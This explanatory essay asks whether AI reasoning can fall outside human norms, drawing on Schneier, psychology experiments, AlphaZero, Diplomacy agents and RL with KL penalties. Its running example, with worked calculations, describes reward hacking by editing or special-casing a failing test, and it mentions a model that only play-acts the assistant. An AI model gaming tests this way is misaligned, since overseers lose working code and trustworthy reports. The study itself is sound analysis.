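# Whether AI systems' reasoning can be alien to human norms and conditioning

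## What does it mean to call an AI system's reasoning alien?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, alien reasoning is reasoning that falls outside the human range. Much of the interest in it comes from a suspicion that people rarely consider every action open to them, because upbringing and social rules exclude many actions before people start weighing their options. A machine without that upbringing might consider those actions, and so might do things that no person would have thought of or thought were allowed.

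Suppose a person and a program are each asked to make a failing software test pass. A software test is a short piece of code that runs other code and checks the result. Here the code should return the number of days in a month. The test checks that it returns 29 for February 2024, but the code ignores leap years and returns 28. One way to make the test pass is to add the leap-year rule to the code. Another is to edit the test so that it checks for 28. A third is to special-case the input, which means adding a line that returns 29 for February 2024 and leaving the faulty code as it is. All three satisfy the instruction as worded, but only the first gives the right answer for February 2028.

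### Training and upbringing

We assume the program is a learned system, meaning an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by humans. An algorithm shows the model part of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used slightly more probable. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or reward to turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent. *Xeno-Interpretability*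 (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises one account of the result, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On this account, pretraining teaches the model to simulate many personas, or characters it can produce in text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. Developers can use it to refine a pretrained model or to train a system from nothing. In self-play, a system learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself, so it needs no human examples. Developers who begin with a policy learned from people often penalise the system for drifting from that policy, which is then called the anchor policy. In the example, the fix, the edited test and the special case all receive the same reward if the only reward is for a passing test. A program that ends up editing the test is reward hacking, which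 means scoring well on the measure of success in a way its designers did not intend.

A norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do, usually backed by approval or punishment. Human programmers, for example, have a norm that, roughly, you do not change a test to suit the code unless the test itself is wrong. They learn it through conditioning, the shaping of habits of thought and action by upbringing, reward, punishment and imitation. A junior programmer copies how others work and notices when a colleague is irritated. After some years, editing the test may no longer come to mind.

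### Schneier's claim

The computer-security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021) that AIs "don't think in terms of the implications, context, norms, and values" that people share. He argued that they consider more types of solution than people do, and that some of those solutions will defeat the purpose of the task. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wanted it to stop bumping into furniture. The owner rewarded it for not setting off its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back.

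In his longer report for the Belfer Center, *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier describes a common sense about how the world works that people gain through socialisation and such a machine lacks. A person asked for coffee will go to the pot or the corner shop. You do not have to tell them not to buy a plantation in Costa Rica, bring you a week-old cup or snatch one from a stranger.

Some of Schneier's examples concern a failure to understand the purpose of a request and have little to do with norms. A norm explains why someone sent for coffee doesn't snatch a stranger's cup. Cost explains why they don't buy a plantation, and they don't bring back a week-old cup because they know what coffee is for. The vacuum cleaner example is similar to the week-old coffee. No norm forbids driving a vacuum cleaner backwards, but the machine didn't understand why its owner disliked the bumps.

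In Schneier's main example, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and switched on the pollution controls only during them. Schneier grants that no AI was involved, but he argues that a person could not design such a cheat without knowing it was one, whereas an AI could, because it "won't have a conception of the box" it is thinking outside. Yet the engineers thought of the cheat and carried it out despite whatever norms they had absorbed about fraud. The Belfer Center report gives many other examples of people exploiting loopholes, from corporate tax shelters to the curved hockey stick. Even a clever hack is therefore no proof of alien reasoning. Special-casing February 2024 is a small version of the Volkswagen trick, and a human programmer could easily come up with it.

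Schneier's claim is also partly out of date, and it fits a reward-trained vacuum cleaner much better than a chatbot. As he acknowledged, most of his examples came from simulated worlds with precise rules. He thought systems that learn human values by taking in all of humanity's writings were many years away, but language models now begin by training on such writings. Whether they also acquire the values is a separate question, but a model that can explain what cheating is has at least some conception of human norms.

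### Earlier versions of the idea

In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compares decision-making machines to magical things from two stories. A machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the paw in *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for two hundred pounds as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener likens a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, and writes that such a machine "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided.

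Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that adjusted themselves using the record of past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. People who played against them reported originality, but it was limited, since the programmer had supplied the list of factors to consider, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and the programs learned only how much weight to give each.

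In a 1984 paper that Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman denied that a single boundary separates things with minds from things without. He proposed a "space of possible minds" with many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", which researchers should map by asking what different systems can and cannot do. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In such a space, systems can be alien to humans in different ways, as a spider and a chess program are both far from people and far from each other.

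In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, drew humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. He considered all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all of these minds have some trait has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore advised against claiming that all minds, or no minds, do a given thing.

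The number of possible minds is a sound warning against generalizing about AIs, but it doesn't show which designs people will build. Training on human text might produce minds close to human ones every time. The warning also applies to Schneier's claim that "AIs don't think in terms of norms," which covers a very large and mixed class. Yudkowsky called the question of what AIs will do a trick question for that reason.

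### Where the difference can lie

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "alien". Some writers use the word to describe capability. In *An Alien Mind*, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Others use it for goals unlike human goals, or for ideas that people were unlikely to have. Pierucci and colleagues also include concepts that people do not possess.

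Capability alone is a poor guide to whether reasoning is alien. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and nobody finds it alien for that. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which matches people's scores, from human-like performance, which also matches their uncertainty and mistakes. Apart from capability, reasoning can differ from the human kind in the actions considered, the concepts used, the steps taken, the motives used to weigh options and the errors made. A system can differ in one of these ways and not in another. Wiener's checkers programs got their concepts from a person but still played moves that the person had not foreseen.

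An AI system's reasoning can differ from a person's in which actions it considers. An experienced programmer's consideration set, the actions she actually weighs, may contain only the fix. A learned system has a proposal distribution, the probabilities with which it puts forward candidate actions before comparing them. Suppose it proposes the fix 90% of the time, the special case 6% and the edited test 4%. On one try it will probably look just like the programmer, but if it draws 50 candidates independently, the chance that at least one edits the test is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Such differences are easy to misjudge from outside, because a programmer who never thought of editing the test and one who thought of it and dismissed it hand in the same fix.

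Concepts determine how a reasoner sees its options. The programmer sees code, which can be wrong, and tests, which define what counts as right. A program might instead divide the same files into lines that affect the result and lines that do not, which would give the tests no special status. People's concepts also differ from one another's. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. Pierucci and colleagues describe a stronger kind of difference. Let M be the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H the part of M that people can relate to their own concepts. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains what they call xeno-representations.

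They argue formally that some properties of an idealised, continuous network state have no description, because finite descriptions are countable and the possible properties are not. The argument covers all possible distinctions, most of which no network uses, and they accept that only experiment can show whether X has members in a trained model. They also point out that researchers mostly search models for concepts they can already name, so failing to find strange ones is weak evidence that none exist.

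Two reasoners might have the same options and concepts but take different steps. The programmer reads the code, suspects leap years and checks the calendar. The program might write two hundred patches and run the test on each, without suspecting any particular cause. Schneier notes that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once and that machines have no comparable limit. Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is working text produced before the answer. It may read much like the programmer's notes, but that doesn't establish how the model arrived at the patch.

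If a programmer and an AI system both see every option and recognise that editing the test is cheating, their motives decide which option they choose. The programmer wants the calendar to work, or knows that a colleague will read the change on Monday, though human motives can also favour cheating, as they did at Volkswagen. The AI system weighs the options according to what its training reinforced, which may be writing working code, passing tests, or doing what a helpful assistant would do. A more extreme possibility, which AI researchers call the Shoggoth view, is that the underlying network is an agent with its own goals and only play-acts the assistant. Pierucci and colleagues report that Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat this as a hypothesis to test.

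Differences between AI and human reasoning are often easiest to see in errors. A programmer in a hurry may write that every year divisible by four is a leap year, forgetting that 1900 was not one. Reviewers know that mistake and look for it. An AI system might get the century rule right and, in the same change, give June 31 days. Schneier's examples of odd errors come from image recognition, where one system mistook a turtle for a rifle and another read a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit of 45.

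### Different, unintelligible, and alike only on the surface

None of the ways to pass the test is hard to understand. Someone who would never have thought of editing the test can see the trick by reading the change. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Artiles and colleagues that uses "alien" in this mild sense, for scientific ideas that existing research communities are unlikely to produce but can follow and check once somebody states them. The backwards vacuum cleaner is, at most, alien in this sense.

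A stronger sense of "alien" would require reasoning that people cannot understand even when they have it in front of them. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, offers a proof that such minds are possible. It argues that a human mind has a finite number of states and some possible minds have far more, so no human could fully understand them. This is a very high standard for full understanding. Engineers understand laptops well enough to repair them, even though a laptop has more states than anyone could hold in mind. Yampolskiy also gives a more usable measure, on which one mind understands another's function if it can accurately predict the other's output. By that measure, people would understand a program that edits the test every time, because they could predict what it would do without knowing how it works internally.

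Wiener described a case in between, in which people may well be able to understand the elements of any machine they make, but might not do so until long after it has acted. A reviewer can explain one edited test in a minute, but that is little help if the program changed ten thousand files overnight.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) imagines an extreme case, an entity whose behaviour is plainly complex but remains unintelligible despite scientists' best efforts. The paper holds that the language of consciousness would not apply to such an entity, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) likewise leaves that region of the map of minds empty. Both papers are about consciousness, but a similar doubt arises for reasoning. If nobody could make sense of what a system did, it is hard to see what would justify saying that it reasons.

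Similar behaviour can also come from different processes. Suppose the person and the program submit the same leap-year fix, character for character. Ying and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels to describe how the two could still differ. The computational level is the problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery. Systems that are alike at one level may differ at another. The two fixes compute the same thing, but one may have come from a hunch about the calendar and the other from two hundred blind attempts. Observing a system can reveal its choices and errors, but identifying its concepts and steps usually requires examining its internals or running carefully designed experiments.

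Even comparing an AI system's behaviour with human behaviour requires data on people, and people vary. Ying and colleagues had 117 participants each answer 30 questions from nine common AI benchmarks. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always gave the official answer would have scored perfectly but answered quite differently from the participants. The same problem applies to the failing test. Some share of human programmers, given the same instruction and a deadline, would edit it. Until someone measures that share, we can't tell whether a program that edits the test 4 times in 100 is outside the human range.

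## How do social norms limit the actions a person considers?

Psychologists have tested whether people leave out immoral actions before they weigh their options. The best-known evidence comes from Phillips and Cushman (2017), *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. They told participants about people with a problem, such as Josh, whose car breaks down near a busy intersection on his way to the airport. Participants judged whether each of several actions was possible or impossible for Josh: an ordinary one (hailing a taxi), an improbable one (fixing the car by banging on it), a physically impossible one (teleporting to the airport), an immoral one (sneaking onto public transport) and an irrational one (selling the car for a ride).

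The stories covered 144 such events. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Half had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least that long before answering. People can't reason much about Josh's situation in 1.5 seconds, so a hurried answer should show which actions they treat as possible by default.

Participants called ordinary actions possible whether they answered quickly or after reflection. Phillips wrote in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* that hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions alone, with as many as half called impossible in a hurry and a quarter on reflection. Combining the two kinds of action may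 explain part of the gap, since Phillips (2017) notes elsewhere that hurry had a smaller effect on judgements of irrational actions. Even on the higher figures, hurried participants called at least half of the immoral actions possible, so social norms are far from screening out all immoral actions.

In the second study, Phillips and Cushman asked instead what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. When people had to hurry, their answers to all of these questions moved closer to their answers about what the person ought to do. The third study asked whether someone was forced to act as they did, which depends on what else they could have done. Phillips and Cushman concluded that people answer this using their quick sense of what is possible, which often leaves out wrong options, rather than their considered one.

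Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the test as a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data. They found the basic effect again, and its size depended on how immoral the act was. They also expected a wartime setting to change the results, because the norms of war permit killing combatants but not civilians, but it did not have the effect they predicted. Perhaps people's defaults come from ordinary life and don't adjust to a situation they have only read about.

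People screen out silly and unlikely actions as well as immoral ones. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, used 240 actions in 12 stories. In one story, Emily is about to serve a birthday cake to her son's class when she realises that it contains nuts, and one child is allergic. She could lie about the nuts, which is immoral, postpone the party for a month, which is silly, or discover a nut-free cake in the house, which is unlikely. Hurried participants were more likely than others to say that silly and unlikely actions were morally unacceptable. They also drew fewer distinctions among wrong actions. Acierno and colleagues asked five moral questions about the same immoral acts, such as whether an act was acceptable and whether someone should do it. The answers to different questions correlated at 0.83 on average when people hurried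 and at 0.23 when they reflected.

The quick sense of what is possible therefore seems to combine norms with several other filters. A reasoner with no norms might still never think of selling a car for a ride to the airport, because it is a terrible deal.

Some of these results have a simpler explanation, since "you can't do that" often means "you aren't allowed to". Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, point out that adults in the study by Acierno and colleagues called immoral actions impossible more than 25% of the time even after deliberating. Presumably some of them took the question to be about permission. Pabla and colleagues tested this explanation on 159 children aged four to seven. They asked some whether a person could do certain things, such as cheat in a game or trip someone, and asked others whether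 anyone had ever done them. The second question can't be about permission, yet children often answered no to it as well. This largely rules out the explanation for children. It remains possible for adults, but it would also have to account for why hurrying makes people think of permission more often.

### What comes to mind

In all these experiments, the researchers listed the actions, and participants judged whether somebody else could perform them. Recognising an action as possible is different from thinking of it yourself. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) observe that most research on decisions starts from a given set of options, whereas in everyday life people usually have to think of the options themselves.

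*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments, with 3,972 US residents, on how people come up with options. The researchers propose that a few actions first come to mind because they have generally turned out well in the past, and that people then work out which of them suits the present situation.

In this model, each action A has a stored value V̂(A), which is the average of how well it has turned out in past situations. It also has a specific value V(A, C) in the current situation C, and a person can find this value only by thinking about the action. A person calls K actions to mind, with probabilities proportional to their stored values, and then chooses among them based on their specific values. For example, steak may have a high stored value but be a bad choice for dinner tonight because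 the guest is vegetarian.

Morris and colleagues ran simulations to show why this is a sensible way to decide. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, working out the specific value of one takes 1 unit of time, performing one takes 25 units, and 1,025 units are available. Someone who evaluates every action has time to perform only the best one, while someone who relies on stored values alone can act 41 times, but often badly. Unless stored and specific values matched perfectly, the best results came from considering between 2 and 12 actions. However, the best action in an unusual situation may never come to mind with this shortcut.

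In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just come from dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had crossed their minds, including those they had rejected at once. Of these foods, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49% scored above the midpoint for how well they suited that evening. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. People thought of foods largely according to what they generally liked, then chose among them largely according to the doctor's orders.

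Options that people generally value tend to come to mind even when they are looking for something else. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would least want for dinner and others which they would most want. People looking for a bad meal thought of dishes they liked over six times as often as people looking for a good meal thought of dishes they disliked. This could be because people know more good dishes than bad ones, but other experiments avoided that problem by using the months of the year. Participants learned how many points each month was worth, then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months worth more points came to mind slightly more often, even though the points no longer mattered.

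None of the nine experiments tested a social norm. Morris and colleagues mention cultural norms only as one of several other influences a full theory would have to include. But their account suggests how a norm could work. If lying has usually ended in trouble, it has a low stored value and should rarely come to mind.

The evidence that punishment works in this way is weak. In one of the month experiments, half of the participants learned the months by losing points, and the months that lost them the fewest points were no more likely to come to mind. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) reports a similar result for a fictional tool. Learning what made the tool better changed the first example people thought of, but learning what made it worse had no effect on children or adults. Norms may therefore limit people's options mainly by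 making approved actions come to mind first. An experienced programmer may fail to think of editing a test only because she thought of fixing the code first.

How common something is also affects what comes to mind. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked some people for the average or the ideal number of hours of television to watch in a day, and others for the first number that came to mind. The estimated average was 3.38 hours, the ideal was 1.63, and the first number to come to mind was 2.87. The first number fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities tested.

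In a second experiment, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called flubbing and showed participants how many minutes 100 people had spent on it in a week. They told one group that long sessions were healthy and another that long sessions were dangerous. The first number of minutes to come to mind averaged about 60 for the first group and 34 for the second. The groups' estimates of the average differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes. The answers fit a model that multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was better than a model that added the two.

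If people multiply an action's frequency by its goodness instead of adding the two, an action that is both rare and bad is much less likely to come to mind. Suppose a programmer has seen colleagues deal with 70% of failing tests by fixing the code, 20% by special-casing the input and 10% by editing the test, and she rates these methods 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for goodness. Multiplying each frequency by its rating gives 0.63, 0.04 and 0.01. Divided by their total, these give fixing the code a 93% chance of coming to mind first, special-casing the input 6% and editing the test about 1.5%. Adding frequency and goodness with equal weight would give editing the test 9%. Multiplication does not rule out the rare, bad action, and the model of Bear and colleagues also includes a small constant that gives every option some chance.

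In some of Bear and colleagues' results, norms did not keep people from thinking of wrongdoing when the question was about it. When people were asked how often a person cheats on a partner in a lifetime, the average estimate was 1.52, the ideal was zero, and the first number to come to mind was 1.73. The first numbers people thought of for bullying among schoolchildren were also slightly above their estimates of the average.

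### How people acquire these defaults

The youngest children see the fewest possibilities, which suggests that upbringing does more than close off options. Pabla and colleagues review research in which children between four and eight often deny that a person could own a pet peacock or drink onion juice. In a study of three- to ten-year-olds, the younger children said that about half of the transgressions they heard about could not happen, including lying to a parent and wearing pyjamas to school. Acierno and colleagues cite studies in which children aged three to five said that stealing would require magic about as often as they said that breaking a physical law would. Pabla and colleagues caution that in most studies children gave such answers no more often than they would by guessing.

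Yet young children lie, cheat, steal and hit. A four-year-old who says that nobody could take another child's toy may still take one. Either children think of these actions when they want something, or they act without considering any options. So what children say is possible is poor evidence of what they consider when they act.

Children learn many norms without anyone punishing them. Acierno and colleagues describe experiments in which children who learned that people usually do something directly concluded that people should do it. In other experiments, young children stepped in when someone played a simple game differently from usual. A child who imitates the people around her can pick up a rule that nobody has stated. Some children also help enforce rules when they are only two or three by protesting at other people's transgressions, and young children can judge which transgressions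 deserve punishment.

The actions children consider possible also vary by culture, as does the effect of age. Pabla and colleagues describe a study in which children aged 4 to 11 in the United States and Nepal heard about people who normally follow social rules. Younger American children and Nepalese children of all ages often said such a person could not choose to break a rule, for example by saying something mean to a friend. Only the older American children said the person could.

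Adults can also acquire new limits. Panizza (2020), in *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, argues that for many people who become vegan for moral reasons, not eating meat eventually stops being a choice. They may start with a deliberate decision, often after learning how farms treat animals, but later meat doesn't occur to them when they wonder what to have for dinner.

### Unthinkable actions

Panizza compares the vegan's dinner to the case of someone who buys a new knife and wants to try it out. The buyer looks for something in the kitchen to cut and doesn't consider stabbing the neighbour, which is neither a failure of imagination nor much of a choice. Panizza draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who wrote in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) that "I can only choose within the world I can see". For Murdoch, much of moral life happens before any decision, in how people pay attention to things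 and describe them to themselves. Two people in the same situation may act differently because they notice different options, even if they would rank any given set of options the same way.

Other philosophers describe people who notice an option and still can't take it. Panizza quotes a vegetarian who said she could not eat a sausage at a friend's house even to be polite. She knows that other people eat sausages and that nothing physically prevents her, but she can't bring herself to do it, and on reflection she would endorse that inability. Bernard Williams called this kind of inability a moral incapacity. Harry Frankfurt used the term volitional necessity for a similar condition, in which people care about something so much that they cannot will themselves to act against it. The usual example is Martin Luther, who refused to recant and said, "Here I stand, I can do no other."

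Williams's phrase "one thought too many" refers to a step of reasoning that a good husband would leave out. In his example, a man can save only one of several people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he first checks whether morality permits a husband to favour his wife, he has had one thought too many. A good husband may know that he could save a stranger, but he doesn't stop to justify saving his wife.

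John McDowell made the related claim that a fully virtuous person gives no weight to the attractions of a wrong action, whereas most people feel the temptation and then resist it. He called such attractions "silenced", as distinct from outweighed reasons, which still count for something. Panizza sees this in the vegetarian guest. The host's embarrassment would normally be a reason to eat the sausage, but the guest doesn't consider it as one.

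On these accounts, a programmer who thinks of editing the test may still find that she can't do it, or may see no attraction in it. Both responses differ from what Phillips and Cushman measured. Once they have a few seconds to think, most people give up the judgement that Josh can't sneak onto a bus. The vegetarian's "I can't" survives reflection, which according to Williams is part of what makes it a moral incapacity. The experiments show a quick habit that people can easily correct, and so are weak evidence about how firmly anyone holds a deep moral commitment.

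### People who look for forbidden options

Social norms do not simply keep wrong actions out of people's minds, since some occupations depend on thinking about them. Hackers, fraudsters and tax planners routinely consider actions that are forbidden or barely permitted, and security testers spend their working days asking how someone might break into a system.

According to Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips and Cushman suggest that people switch between two ways of thinking about possible actions. They use a morally limited one for their own behaviour and that of people close to them, and a wider one for everybody else, because it would be dangerous never to imagine that a stranger might harm them. On this view, a security tester uses an ordinary ability to think about what other people might do, and a fraudster uses the same ability to plan his own actions.

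The two-stage account of Morris and colleagues offers another explanation, which is that actions come to mind because they have worked before. Loopholes have worked for a tax planner many times, so after twenty years in the job she may think of an offshore company sooner than of paying the tax. The same process would keep most other people from thinking of loopholes.

These cases show that the limits depend on a person's history and can change with a new job. Rule-breakers can have limits too. A tax planner who immediately thinks of using an offshore company may never think of bribing the inspector, and a hacker who would happily read a stranger's email may not consider stealing from a friend's coat.

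### What "the human consideration set" can mean

The actions people consider depend on their culture, their work and how long they have to think, so there is no single human consideration set. People seem to be aware of this variation. In an experiment that Phillips's laboratory reports in PhilLab's *Latest Works*, participants inferred what other people valued from the options those people thought of, even the ones they didn't choose. For example, we would think differently of a colleague who mentioned editing the test, even if she then fixed the code.

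The phrase can still have two useful meanings. It can mean the few actions that a typical member of some group would consider for a given task in a given time. Norms strongly influence this set, which researchers can measure by asking people what came to mind. It can also mean every action that at least some people would consider, which is a far larger set. Suppose only 1 programmer in 50 would think of editing the test. A typical programmer would not consider it, but in a company of 200 programmers who think independently, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. An action falls outside the larger set only if practically nobody in any culture or trade would think of it, so the set includes a loophole that an experienced tax planner would spot.

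## What determines which actions a trained system considers?

Many trained systems also narrow their options before they choose. People in the experiments by Morris and colleagues called a few foods to mind and then picked one that suited the evening. Similarly, in these systems a proposal distribution supplies a few candidates, and a search or a reward then compares them. The systems differ mainly in where their proposals come from and in how they come to try actions they rarely propose.

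### Choosing which moves to examine

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. It chooses moves in much the same way as its Go-playing predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move, called the prior, and an estimate of who will win. The program then runs simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

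Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P(a) is its prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The program tries moves with high priors early, but it keeps trying them only if their results are good.

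Suppose that c is 1, that results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and that an untried move starts with a Q of 0. The program has tried only one move, which has a prior of 0.6 and an average result of 0.3. Another move with a prior of 0.05 gets its first simulation after about 60 others. With a prior of 0.001, it would get its first only after more than 90,000. AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations for each move it played, so it would not simulate this legal and possibly brilliant move at all.

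Silver and colleagues dealt with this by adding random noise to the priors during self-play. The noise has a weight of 0.25, so if it assigns 0.2 to the neglected move, the move's prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.05 and the search soon tries it. After each game, training shifts the network's priors towards the share of simulations each move received, so a move that turns out well starts with a higher prior next time.

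In earlier versions of AlphaGo, the network first learned its priors from the games of human experts, so the search began with moves that experts tend to play. AlphaGo Zero began with a random network. It also dropped a rule against filling in one's own eyes, a rule that Silver and colleagues say all previous programs had used. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's own stones, and filling one is usually a blunder. AlphaGo Zero could consider such moves and had to learn when they were bad.

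### Finding one action among 10²⁰

A Go player has at most 362 possible moves, counting a pass. In the board game Diplomacy, all players write orders for their armies and fleets at the same time, and an action is a player's complete set of orders. A player can have up to 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, so a turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions. No program can assign a prior probability to each of them and search the whole list.

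*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play and beat top human players in a two-player version. For each player, DORA draws 250 actions from a proposal network and keeps the 50 most probable. Another network estimates how good each resulting position would be. DORA uses these estimates to compute an approximate equilibrium, a mix of actions for each player such that no player could do better by changing only their own mix. Training then makes the proposal network more likely to propose the actions in the equilibrium.

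An action that never gets into the 50 can't be part of the equilibrium, so the network doesn't learn to propose it. Ordinary random exploration doesn't help, because DORA picks its random actions from the same 50. Drawing from all legal actions would hardly be better. In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, France is about to gain a strong position, and only two of Austria's possible actions would prevent it. A random draw would pick one of those two about once in a million times, so even 250 draws would have only a 0.025% chance of including one.

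DORA looks for new candidates by making small changes to actions that are already good. It takes a probable action from the equilibrium, picks a random place on the map and gives new random orders to the player's units next to it. During training it builds a pool of 1,000 such variations and tests each against what the opponents are likely to do. If the best one is a clear enough improvement, DORA adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium.

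Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the agent using Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength. The version without such a search reached 927, the one that filled the pool with random legal actions reached 956, and the one that made local changes reached 1,023. The 96-point gap between the first and last versions means that the stronger should score about 63% against the weaker. Local changes work well because they leave most of a good action intact, but they would presumably miss a good action that differs in every part from those DORA already plays.

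### Drawing one word at a time

A language model can take even more actions, since every possible text is one. It builds a text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network scores every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but that many correct answers are so improbable that the model will never produce them in practice.

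Developers often remove improbable tokens altogether. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 95%, and discards the rest. Suppose a model is repairing the leap-year code and its next token decides the method, with a 90% chance of fixing the code, 6% of special-casing the input and 4% of editing the test. The first two add up to 96%, so top-p sampling discards the third. The cutoff, rather than anything the model learned about tests, would prevent it from starting to edit the test at this point.

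This procedure doesn't compare whole answers, though a model may compare options in its chain of thought, or a developer may draw several answers and keep the best. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm compares the answers. In GRPO, a popular method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

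Training adds a new option only if the model happens to write it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all eight answers in a group are wrong, as happens on very hard problems, each scores 0, the same as the group's average, so the model learns nothing from its rewards. The model therefore gets no help in finding a new approach on the problems that most require one.

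### How reward can overturn a norm

Training can penalise a system for moving away from an anchor policy learned from people. The system is then trained to maximise its average reward minus a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the anchor. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using such a penalty to keep a later Diplomacy agent close to human play.

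At the policy with the highest total, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another brings no gain. This requires r(a) − β × log(new(a) / anchor(a)) to be the same for every action that the policy uses, and solving for new(a) gives

new(a) = anchor(a) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

In this formula, anchor(a) is the probability of action a under the anchor policy, new(a) is its probability after training, and r(a) is its reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β gives reward more weight. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

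Suppose the bug in the calendar code is so hard to find that honest repairs pass the test only half the time, and further training can't improve this rate. An edited test always passes, so if a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, editing the test earns 0.5 more on average. Programmers rarely do it, so a model trained on their work gives it a probability of only 0.001. With β at 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of editing the test by exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability to about 13%. With β at 0.05, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the probability is about 96%. Halving the penalty therefore makes editing the test the model's usual behaviour, even though it learned the same norm from people in both cases.

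A system may therefore inherit a human norm only as a low probability of violating it, which a large enough reward can overturn. The anchor formula resembles the product of frequency and goodness that Bear and colleagues fitted to people's first thoughts, but it uses the exponential of reward, so a moderate advantage in reward can outweigh even extreme rarity.

Training is less likely to weaken the norm when following it earns as much reward as breaking it. Wu and colleagues prove that if every correct answer earns the same reward, training under this formula multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. If a bug is so easy that fixing the code passes the test every time, just as editing the test does, a model that starts out 20 times more likely to fix the code than to edit the test will still be 20 times more likely to do so after training. Developers can also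 build the norm into the reward. If a reviewer catches edited tests and gives them a reward of 0, editing the test earns 0.5 less than an honest repair, and with β at 0.1 its probability falls from 0.001 to about 0.000007.

An action with an anchor probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Softmax rules out an exact zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. If editing the test had an anchor probability of one in a trillion, its probability after training would still be only about 2 in 100 million, even with β at 0.05.

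### Without norms, a different set of options

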